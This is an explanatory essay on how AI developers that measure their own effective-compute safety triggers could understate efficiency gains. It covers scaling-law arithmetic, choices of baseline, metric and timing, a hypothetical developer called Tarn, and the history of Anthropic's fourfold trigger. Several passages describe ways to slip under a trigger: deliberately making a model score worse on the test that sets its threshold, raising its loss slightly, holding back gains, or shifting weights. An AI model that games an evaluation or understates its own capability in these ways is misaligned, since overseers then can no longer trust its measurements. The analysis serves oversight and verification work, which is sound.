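# Incentives for AI developers to understate efficiency gains when they measure their own thresholds

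## Effective compute and thresholds that developers measure themselves

Some AI developers have committed to extra safety work, such as a full round of tests for dangerous capabilities, once their models have improved by a set amount. The developer usually measures this improvement itself. A threshold is self-measured when the party that would have to do the extra work also determines whether its models have crossed the threshold.

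Models improve for two broad reasons: developers use more computation to train them, and they find training methods that get more out of the same computation. Outsiders can estimate the amount of computation reasonably well, but the gain from better methods shows up mainly in a developer's private experiments. A developer that reports a smaller gain than it has made will seem further from the threshold, and can delay or avoid the safety work that reaching it would require. This possibility does not prove that any developer has underreported its gains.

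### Training compute, scaling laws and algorithmic efficiency

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, most often floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is a total, not a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would therefore need more than 50,000 such chips running nonstop for a week.

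Developers judge a model partly by its loss, the amount of error in its predictions. They usually measure loss on text kept out of the training data. A scaling law is a fitted curve relating training compute to a model's error or score. As compute grows, loss falls quite smoothly along such a curve, while scores on practical tests rise less predictably. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10²² operations.

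Each curve describes one training method, and a better method has a better curve. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers raise it with new model designs, new training procedures and better use of data. Estimates of how fast it rises vary widely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the computation used in training every nine months, or about a 2.5-fold increase a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Some of that spread may arise because the estimates cover different periods or measure different things. Still, when published estimates differ by a factor of twenty, a developer has a lot of leeway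 in the figure it reports.

The efficiency term has also become more important. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some of them far fewer. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that these included models at the frontier of capability, and that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Tracking those models by raw computation alone would have missed much of that progress.

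### Effective compute

Effective compute is meant to combine the gains from more computation and better training methods into one number. It is the computation a fixed older training method would have needed to match a new model's performance. Suppose a new method reaches the old score with a quarter of the computation. If the developer then uses the new method with the original amount of computation, and the saving holds at that scale, effective compute is four times as high even though the raw number of operations is the same. The multiplier K, which is 4 in this example, is the new model's effective compute divided by that of the baseline model against which the developer measures the change.

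In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes what he considers a natural way for a company to calculate effective compute. The company measures how well its new model performs, then uses the scaling curve of last year's method to estimate how much computation that method would have needed to perform equally well. Nobody trains the old-method model at the larger size, so effective compute rests on an estimate, unlike a raw count of the operations that chips performed.

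Effective compute is also a relative metric, as Heim and Koessler stress. The claim that a model has "four times the effective compute" is incomplete unless the developer names the comparison model and the measure of performance, as in four times the effective compute relative to GPT-4's test loss. They find no agreement on which measure to use. Loss is easy to obtain and changes smoothly, but it may be a poor guide to what a model can do in the world. Tests of practical ability are more closely related to the risks that matter, but they are harder to run and more sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and their scores can jump suddenly.

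Even loss, the more technical of these options, can mislead when developers measure it in different units. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for perplexity, another way of expressing loss, as a metric that developers could share when they set safety standards. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that the usual figure is an average per token, the fragment of text that a model predicts in one step. Anthropic cuts words into more tokens than OpenAI does, so its models get a lower loss per token, and a naive comparison would place them closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's, even though neither company had cheated.

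There is also disagreement about when to measure. Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training) and then refine it, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Yet that stage can greatly improve a model's capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built by giving GPT-4o further training in reasoning and more computation to use when answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1-high scored 77%, though the extra training probably took less than a tenth as much computation as pre-training. A developer using GPT-4o as the baseline would find a large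 gain if it measured after the reasoning training, but none if it measured before.

For these reasons, Heim and Koessler judge effective compute harder to measure than training compute and harder for outsiders to verify. They consider it suited to internal use by companies, which have the necessary tools and data, but recommend against using it in regulation for now. Their case for training compute as the regulator's first filter was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because Epoch AI's comparison and McCandlish's disclosure both suggest that training compute has become a poorer guide to capability. This makes effective compute more tempting to rely on, even though it is no easier to verify.

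### Three kinds of obligation

Developers and governments attach obligations to measured progress in different ways, and the room for understatement differs with them.

A trigger for re-testing is a measured value at which a developer must repeat its safety assessment. For example, a company might promise a full assessment whenever effective compute has grown fourfold since the last one. Keeping that promise requires comparing a new model with an older one, so the points above about the choice of baseline, metric and moment apply here too.

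A threshold on the rate of progress takes effect when AI capabilities improve some set number of times faster than they used to. This is measured by the slope ratio, the recent rate of improvement divided by the earlier rate. OpenAI's published loss figures illustrate the calculation, although they are not tied to any such threshold. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, a slope ratio of roughly seven. Anyone can redo this arithmetic, but outsiders cannot reproduce the data points, because OpenAI measured them on a dataset drawn from its own codebase.

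Legal thresholds mostly use raw operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026), applies to models above 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The European Commission can revise the EU figure as algorithms improve, but a revision applies to every developer at once and requires no efficiency estimate for any single model. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws as well (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). No law in force appears to use effective compute as its trigger, though this is less certain for New York and Illinois than for California and the EU.

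Developers also count their own raw operations, and that count involves some judgement. Epoch AI notes that when a small model is distilled, meaning that it learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, rules typically count the computation for the small model but not for the larger one. Unlike an estimate of effective compute, though, a raw count can be checked against evidence outside the research team. Heim and Koessler observe that a company renting out the chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without learning anything about the customer's methods.

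### Who measures and who pays

A developer that crosses a threshold has to devote skilled staff and computing time to a full safety assessment, may need stronger security depending on the results, and may have to delay a release while competitors go ahead. When the developer also chooses the baseline, the metric and the date of measurement, the figure comes from the party with the most to lose if it is high. Public officials have begun to object in general terms to arrangements of this sort. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, complained in November 2026 that leaving regulation to AI companies was "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The recommendations in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification. SB 53 is currently milder.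 GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims.

Verifying the raw compute count would not be enough to verify K, because K depends on both the growth in raw compute and the gain in efficiency, and a low figure for either reduces it. If the developer whose new method needs a quarter of the old computation reports that it needs half, K comes out at 2 instead of 4 and does not reach a fourfold threshold. An inspector who checked every chip and hour of running time would still find the operations correctly reported. To catch the discrepancy, the inspector would need the old method's scaling curve and the new model's performance, and developers guard both. Kaplan writes that labs rarely share loss data, and Pachocki concedes that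 publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. This secrecy has an ordinary commercial motive, but it also shields a low efficiency figure from scrutiny.

A figure can come out too low in three ways, and they differ a great deal in blame.

The mildest form of understatement is honest error. Some methods help large models far more than small ones. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a technique that has the same effect as 1.1 times the compute in a small training run and 4 times the compute in a run 100,000 times larger. A team that tested such a technique only on small models, and assumed that the gain stayed the same at larger scales, would underreport it.

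A developer's choice among defensible methods is harder to judge. Davidson also describes a second calculation, which estimates how well the new method would have done with last year's budget. In his made-up example, it gives a gain of 2.5, while the more obvious calculation gives about 3. He has a good reason to prefer it, since he wants to forecast what happens when AI takes over AI research and the supply of computation stays nearly constant. A developer could adopt the same calculation to keep its total under a trigger and still report nothing false.

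For thresholds that developers measure themselves, understatement means reporting a smaller efficiency gain than a neutral measurer would, either through falsehood or by choosing among defensible methods. Honest error doesn't count as understatement. False reporting is the most serious of the three, as when a developer finds a fourfold gain and records a twofold one, or deliberately has a model do badly on the test that determines its score. Readers can't tell from the published number which of the three produced it. Looking for a pattern of low results over time is also unreliable, because honest errors can be consistently low too, as they are when methods that favour large models are tested at small scale.

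Developers also have reasons to make their efficiency look good, because it appeals to customers, investors and prospective staff. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that the legal threshold for large developers be lowered to 10²⁵ operations, and McCandlish acknowledged that the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. This counts against the idea that developers always understate their efficiency. It is weaker evidence about self-measured thresholds, because McCandlish disclosed a range of raw computation and did not publish a multiplier that could have triggered one of Anthropic's own obligations.

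## How the choice of baseline, metric and timing changes the result

Tarn, a hypothetical developer whose numbers are also invented, has promised to run a full safety assessment whenever its models' effective compute has grown fourfold, the factor that Anthropic has used. Tarn counts its operations honestly and records its test results accurately, but it still has to decide which curve to fit, which older model to compare with, what to test and when. Several of those decisions can move K above or below 4.

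### From a loss figure to K

Tarn begins with the scaling law of its old training method. A common form is

L = E + A × C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C is training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much compute Tarn used, because no model can predict text perfectly. L − E is the reducible error. The constant A sets the size of this error, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Tarn estimates E, A and a by training a series of small models with the old method and fitting a curve to their losses.

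To find effective compute, Tarn runs the law backwards. It takes the new model's loss and solves for the compute at which the old method would have reached it:

C_eff = ((L_new − E) / A)^(−1/a)

It then does the same for the baseline model and divides one result by the other. A cancels out, leaving

K = ((L_new − E) / (L_old − E))^(−1/a)

K is therefore the ratio of new to old reducible error, raised to the power of −1/a. Because a is small, the exponent is large in magnitude. At a = 0.05 it is −20, so a 1% fall in reducible error raises K by about 22%.

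Suppose Tarn's new model has 6.5% less reducible error than the baseline model. If a = 0.050, K is about 3.8 and Tarn owes no assessment, but if a = 0.048, K is about 4.06 and Tarn owes one. If Tarn used twice as much raw compute as before, the gain from better methods would be 1.92 at a = 0.050 and 2.03 at a = 0.048.

Honest researchers disagree about exponents by much more than 0.002. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted an exponent of 0.093. They cite one earlier study that found values from 0.092 to 0.106, and another that found 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If reducible error fell by 12%, K would be 4.0 at an exponent of 0.092, 3.3 at 0.106 and 2.3 at 0.154. The first two exponents come from the same study, but using the third with a loss measured on other data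 would be a mistake.

The estimate of E matters less when the other constants are refitted with it. Suppose the baseline model's loss is 2.400, the new model's is 2.3675 and E is 1.90, which gives the same 6.5% fall. If Tarn lowered E to 1.85 and left a at 0.050, K would drop from 3.8 to 3.4. A proper refit would also lower a, returning K to roughly 3.8. Changing one constant without refitting the others has little technical justification, so a reviewer should be suspicious of it.

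Other adjustments are easier to defend. A team might leave out its smallest training runs because they behave differently from large ones, or give more weight to recent runs because it tuned them better. Either could shift a by 0.002. A reviewer would want to know whether Tarn chose the curve before it saw the new model's loss, and whether the researchers planning its next training run use the same curve. Tarn has a strong reason to get the planning curve right, because it will spend a lot of money based on it.

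### Which older model, and which older method

Tarn's next two models each have three times the effective compute of the one before. If Tarn compares each model with its predecessor, neither reaches the fourfold threshold. But the two steps together make a ninefold gain, so if the first model in the series was the last to get a full assessment, Tarn has passed more than twice its limit without doing another. This could continue indefinitely. Four successive 3.9-fold gains would multiply effective compute by more than 230 without reaching the threshold at any step.

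Comparing each model with its predecessor is reasonable in itself. It needs the least extrapolation, and it gives the right answer if Tarn fully assessed each predecessor. A baseline that moves forward without an assessment is a warning sign. If Tarn publishes its multipliers, anyone can multiply those since the last full assessment to find the total efficiency gain.

Tarn also has to choose which old training method's curve to use when it converts loss into compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with the LSTM design, which was common before 2017, and with the Transformer design, on which today's language models are based. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's curve is steeper, so its advantage grows with the size of the training run.

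If the old method has exponent a and the new one has exponent b, the efficiency gain at compute C is proportional to C^(b/a − 1). The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, but if b is larger, it grows as the developer adds compute, even without further inventions.

Measured progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues suppose that developers train a series of Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token, and that each model gets more compute than the last. The efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when these models are compared with LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when the same models are compared with ordinary Transformers.

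Suppose Tarn trains such a model with three times the compute of its last one and changes nothing else. K is 3 if the reference is an ordinary Transformer, but about 4.4 if it is an LSTM and the gain grows with compute at the pace these figures imply. A company that wanted the lower number could reasonably defend using the Transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues warn that old reference methods can overstate progress relative to current models. The choice would look worse if Tarn had used the LSTM for years and replaced it just as K approached 4.

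It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical models to published results and found that changes in the exponents had contributed very little. It estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated 3,360 times. Studies of this kind usually treat efficiency as a residual, the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the newer evidence conclusive against the simple version of that method, which assumes the same gain at every scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is more cautious, noting that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations or below and that the conclusions extend about five orders of magnitude further. The gain appears to grow with scale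 in the range tested, but few people outside the large developers could check its size in a frontier training run.

Tarn can also choose the scale at which it measures the gain. Full-size training runs are expensive, so researchers usually test a new method on small models first. Suppose the new method is worth a factor of 1.6 in a test run with a thousandth of the compute, and the exponents are 0.048 for the old method and 0.050 for the new one. At full scale, the gain grows by a third, to about 2.13. If Tarn also doubles its raw compute, K is 3.2 using the small test and 4.3 using the full-scale figure. Cost is a good excuse for relying on the small test before the full-scale run, but a poor one afterwards, when Tarn can use the finished model's loss to correct the estimate.

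Small tests can also overstate gains. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from separately tested improvements and got a factor of 21.7, but the improvements used together gave only 7.9. A developer that calculated its K by multiplying gains from separate experiments could easily overstate it.

The result also depends on how well Tarn tunes the old method. Gundlach and colleagues describe training settings as fickle and acknowledge that better ones for the LSTM might narrow the gap they measured. They give the example of SGD, an older procedure for adjusting a model's parameters. Researchers long thought it worse than its successor, Adam, for training Transformers, but more recent work found only a small difference with the right settings. A fair comparison requires Tarn to tune both methods with equal care. But if it improves the old method using tricks it learned from the new one,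 part of the new method's gain is counted in the baseline instead.

The result also depends on which data the developer uses to train the baseline. Epoch AI suggests that most of the measured gain may come from better training data and not from better algorithms, though it isn't sure the numbers add up. Suppose better data supplied a factor of 1.5 in Tarn's 4.06-fold gain. If Tarn fits the old curve by training the old design on the old data, K is 4.06. If it retrains the old design on the new data, K is 2.7. Researchers have to use the new data for both designs if they want to isolate the effect of the new design. That makes much less sense for a safety trigger, because a model is just as capable when the gain comes from better data. Tarn could remove most of the doubt by reporting both figures.

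Researchers face the same problems even when no obligation depends on the answer. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. They modelled capability as k × log(compute) + b, where k is the capability gained per unit of log(compute) and b reflects the quality of the training method. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe, and three generations of Meta's LLaMA models qualified. The yearly efficiency gain is e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the year's rise in b. With the average k of 0.168 and a rise of 0.297, the gain is about sixfold.

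If Ho and colleagues had relied on a single generation of LLaMA models, their estimate would have been 5 for the original LLaMA, 4 for LLaMA 2 and 20 for LLaMA 3.1. Their central estimate rose from 6 to 9 when they tracked the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable models. They were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but kept it because they saw no strong reason to drop it. A developer that wanted to avoid a trigger could share that suspicion and would have a stronger motive to drop the result.

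### What to measure

Tarn's newest model shows a fivefold gain on code and a threefold gain on science. The company combines these into one number, K, using the geometric mean, which suits quantities that multiply together. With equal weights, K is 3.87. With 60% of the weight on code, K is 4.08, and it reaches the trigger of 4 once code has about 56% of the weight. An ordinary average with equal weights would give exactly 4.

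All of these are defensible. Equal weights are simple, while extra weight on code would make sense if Tarn's main worry were AI that speeds up AI research. Uneven gains like these occur in practice. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The weights may also be less visible than a percentage in a policy document. In Ho and colleagues' method, splitting one test into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its influence, even though the questions are the same. If the weights or the list of tests changed after the scores came in, and each change gave more weight to the subject with the smaller gain, Tarn would need to explain why.

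Tarn could avoid weighting by using the pretrained model's loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can be used to predict how strong a model will be after pre-training. Its weakness as a trigger is that it leaves out any changes made to the model after pre-training.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when its reinforcement learning began, and 71% after 8,000 steps. That training used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Equal losses give a K of 1, whatever constants the developer puts into the formula. Yet Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift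 to reasoning models improved capability as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, which is well over a fourfold trigger.

For a similar reason, perplexity does not capture the benefit of extra computation when a model answers a question. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that a model's perplexity does not fall when it uses chain-of-thought reasoning, which means working through a problem in writing before answering. Practical tests can capture the benefit, but only if Tarn gives the model enough time to think and the tools it would normally have.

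Distillation creates a different problem when a developer estimates effective compute by multiplying raw compute by a standard efficiency factor. Suppose Tarn trains a large model with three times the baseline's compute and methods that are twice as efficient, so K is 6. It keeps this model in-house and uses it to teach a small one, which needs only a tenth as much compute. By the same calculation, the small model's K is 0.6, although it may perform almost as well as its teacher. Epoch AI cites the real example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. There can be good statistical reasons to exclude distilled models, and Ho and colleagues did so because distillation distorts the relationship between compute and capability. But if a distilled model beats the baseline on nearly every test and has a K below 1, the calculation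 has left out what the model gained from its teacher.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* roughly estimates how much a loss-based measure omits. Among open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed pre-training loss rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models, where a self-measured threshold would matter most.

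Loss sometimes gives the larger number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pre-training barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came from later stages. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but two broad capability indices showed no similar change in pace. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Whatever the cause, a developer free to switch measures could have used loss in the earlier period and a capability index in the later one, and reported slow progress in both. Developers sometimes need to switch because models become too capable for old tests. Publishing both measures for a few overlapping models would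 show whether the switch had lowered the result.

There is some evidence that developers recognise the incentive. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. A trigger based on pre-training loss would do the same, because gains from reinforcement learning would never count towards it.

A developer could also deliberately make its model score worse on the metric. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice that trick, but in the example with a = 0.048 and K = 4.06, Tarn would only need to raise the new model's loss by about 0.0003 to bring K below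 4. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could look for tampering by reading the training code and data, and by training the model further to draw out any abilities the company had hidden. They concede that it can be unclear whether a change counts as tampering. A new tokenizer, or training the model to predict several tokens at once, can have good engineering reasons and still make the loss hard to compare with earlier results.

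### When to measure

Tarn trains its models in stages over several months, and K depends on which version it measures. Suppose K is 3.8 when pre-training ends, and reinforcement learning then improves the model as much as another doubling of compute would have. Measuring the finished model would give about 7.6. Measuring early lets Tarn find out sooner whether it owes an assessment and gives it time to prepare one, but this does not explain why it would not measure again when training ends. A reviewer could check whether the version Tarn measured is the version it later used. Leaving out the gains from reinforcement learning was becoming more serious in 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

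Measuring only at release can also miss a developer's strongest model. Suppose Tarn finishes a model with a K of 6 in March, uses it for its own research until September, and then releases a smaller version with a K of 3.5. Because the stronger model is never released, it never sets off the trigger. Companies do have models that are ahead of their products. For example, the chart that Cotra and Denain made from OpenAI's loss figures marks one internal model separately from the released ones. Tarn could fairly object that it trains many experimental models, discards most of them, and cannot assess them all, but this objection gets weaker the more its staff rely on the model. Records of internal use would show whether they were still experimenting with it or using it for regular work.

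Tarn can also hold back an efficiency gain for a later run. Suppose its researchers have found methods that raise efficiency by a factor of 2.5, and it has twice as much compute as before, enough for a K of 5. It could use all the new methods with only 1.5 times the compute, for a K of 3.75. Or it could use all the compute but leave out some of the methods, so that efficiency rises by a factor of 1.9 and K is 3.8. Thomas Larsen, in *Preliminary analysis of capping pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, calls the gap between what companies can train and what they have trained "algorithmic overhang". He adds that if a company uses its best methods in ever smaller runs, the unused capacity is compute instead, and the total is the same.

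A neutral measurer would also find a K of 3.75 for the smaller run. If Tarn's promise covers only the models it has trained, holding back postpones the obligation without understating the gain. Tarn would be understating its progress if it presented 3.75 as the full extent of it.

Larsen and colleagues warn that others could steal stored progress, and that a company that abandoned its limit could catch up very quickly. If Tarn saved its whole 2.5-fold gain and combined it with a twofold gain found the following year, efficiency would jump fivefold in one run. The trigger would work, but the assessors would face a bigger change than the fourfold step it was meant to catch. Even so, a developer that holds back gains to stay under a threshold trains weaker models in the meantime, and Larsen and colleagues favour slowing down because the delay does harm overall only if the later acceleration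 outweighs the time gained.

Progress can also accumulate without any plan. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 probably reflects ordinary research efforts producing results at the same time. OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model Spud as the result of two years of research arriving at once. gw offers this as the default explanation and does not claim to have proved it. A sudden jump is therefore poor evidence that a company was hiding something. Internal documents would be stronger evidence, especially if they showed that a method had passed its large-scale tests and that managers left it out because of the trigger. A long series of runs that all ended just below 4 would also deserve an explanation.

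### How small choices combine

Because K is a product, small reductions compound. Suppose a neutral measurer would put Tarn's K at 4.8. If Tarn makes three decisions that each lower it by 6%, perhaps about the exponent, the weights and how well to tune the old method, it would report 3.99. A reviewer who examined each decision separately might object to none of them.

The direction in which Tarn's choices move K can reveal more than the size of the change. If Tarn faced ten independent choices with no clear right answer, and all ten lowered K, that would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. But real choices are rarely independent, because a single sensible habit, such as preferring recent methods as a reference, can settle several at once. The reviewer would also have to know which options Tarn rejected and when, and Tarn could publish its K every year without disclosing either.

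## The fourfold trigger in Anthropic's policy and similar rules elsewhere

Tarn's promise is based on one in version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) committed to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI adopted a similar rule with a factor of two, and Google DeepMind adopted one with a factor of six. All three companies have since dropped these fixed factors and rely more on their own judgement of whether a model has improved enough to need a new assessment.

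METR introduced this type of safety policy in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers that had published one. Anthropic's is the most useful to follow because Anthropic kept its fourfold trigger longest and changed the wording around it several times.

### Version 1.0

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It placed its models of the time at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities exceeded what its security measures could handle.

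Serious tests take time and often require fine-tuning the model first, so Anthropic could not test continuously. Its policy instead required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

Anthropic also aimed to make its warning tests cautious, so that a model would trigger them while it was still a factor of six in effective compute short of the abilities that worried the company. If a model narrowly avoids triggering the tests, real danger could begin at about six times its effective compute. Anthropic would test again at four times that model's effective compute, which leaves a margin of a factor of 1.5.

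That factor is also the most by which Anthropic could mismeasure K without losing the buffer's protection. If its figures were a third too low, it would record a fourfold gain when the real gain was sixfold, and the next tests would come just as the model became dangerous. This assumes the buffer really was sixfold, but Anthropic claimed only to have aimed for that size.

Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. Gains from fine-tuning therefore counted towards the fourfold trigger, but Anthropic's example of a suitable measure, loss on a test set, can miss most of them. Anthropic also chose the test data, fitted the curve and made the measurements. The policy did not state a baseline for the fourfold increase, though "every 4x" most naturally means since the last evaluation, which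 would add small increases together.

The company had less discretion over timing, because it could not underreport a date. If effective compute grew smoothly, it would have to grow 256-fold a year (4 × 4 × 4 × 4) to set off the fourfold trigger within three months. Progress comes in jumps, though, so K mattered when a single large training run could reach the trigger between two scheduled tests.

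Version 1.0 also left room for judgment. If a model set off the warning tests, Anthropic could conclude that the tests had been too cautious, write new ones, update the policy and resume training.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compared it with Claude 3 Opus, until then its strongest model. On an internal coding test, which asks a model to fix a bug or add a feature in an open-source codebase from a written description, Opus solved 38% of the problems and the new model solved 64%. Anthropic also stated that the new model did not reach the fourfold threshold for its full evaluation protocol. The statement did not include a value for K, or any curve or test data from which anyone could calculate one.

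Although the model fell below the threshold, Anthropic still ran safety tests before release, concluded that the model remained at ASL-2, and gave the UK's AI Safety Institute early access. The three-month rule also applied, regardless of the value of K. Opus had come out in March, so a round of tests would have been due at about that time anyway.

Critics argued that the threshold might be too high if a model could improve that much at a task relevant to autonomous AI without reaching it. One critic proposed that Anthropic promise to revisit the threshold whenever a model did at least 10% better on a test of dangerous capabilities than the company's main metric had predicted. Outsiders did not know whether the coding score had surprised Anthropic. The company should have known, since version 1.0 required it to forecast a model's capabilities before each training run, but those forecasts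 were internal.

A rise from 38% to 64% does not by itself show that K was above 4. The odds of solving a problem (successes divided by failures) increase by a factor of 2.9. If each doubling of effective compute multiplies those odds by 1.8, K is about 3.5, but if it multiplies them by 1.6, K is about 4.8. Both rates are invented, and only Anthropic had the data to estimate the real one.

A low K could have other innocent explanations. Anthropic may have improved coding in particular, which would fit the uneven strengths that Ho and colleagues later found in Claude models. Much of the gain may also have come from fine-tuning, which a measure based on loss would largely miss. Anthropic's own definition should have counted such gains, so this would explain a low K but not quite justify it. Anthropic also published the coding result itself, which would have been foolish if it were trying to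 hide progress from its safety reviewers, although it had a commercial reason to publish.

A more technical criticism concerned overtraining, which means training a small model on more data than makes the best use of the compute. Developers do this because small models are cheaper to run. Suppose model A makes the best use of its compute. Model B is a third of A's size and trains on nine times as much data, so it uses three times the compute to reach about the same performance. Model C is three times A's size and trains on three times A's data, which takes nine times A's compute and three times B's. A developer that calculates effective compute by multiplying raw compute by an efficiency factor would record two threefold increases, from A to B and from B to C, and neither would reach the fourfold trigger. But because B performs about as well as A, the step from B to C was really a ninefold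 increase.

The critic suspected that Sonnet was more overtrained than Opus. If so, this method would have made Sonnet's K too high, so it cannot explain why Sonnet stayed under the threshold. But if Anthropic then used Sonnet as the baseline, the next model's K could be too low. Measuring by performance avoids this problem, because B then has a K of 1 relative to A, and C has a K of 9 relative to either. Version 1.0's wording suggests measuring by performance, but the people discussing the case could not tell which method Anthropic had used.

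The case shows that an outsider could do little to check the claim that a model's K was below 4, but it is not evidence that Anthropic understated K.

### A longer interval and a clearer baseline

When Anthropic replaced version 1 of its policy in October 2024, it also reported that its first compliance review had found a few lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it had been unclear about how and where to record changes to some placeholder tests. On some evaluations, it might have got slightly better results from its models with standard techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk, and said it had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations.

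The weak testing technique is the most relevant lapse here, because it makes a model look less capable than it is. It looks more like an honest error than deliberate understatement, since Anthropic disclosed it and thought it had little effect, but Anthropic was assessing its own mistake. None of the examples it gave concerned the calculation of effective compute, so either the calculation was sound or the review did not look at it closely.

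Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better process for tracking compliance. More flexibility would also make lapses harder to see. Outsiders know about the three-day delay because version 1.0 set a specific deadline.

Version 2.0 kept the factor of four but lengthened the time interval from three months to six. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. This is plausible, since a rushed test that misses a dangerous ability is less useful than a careful one three months later.

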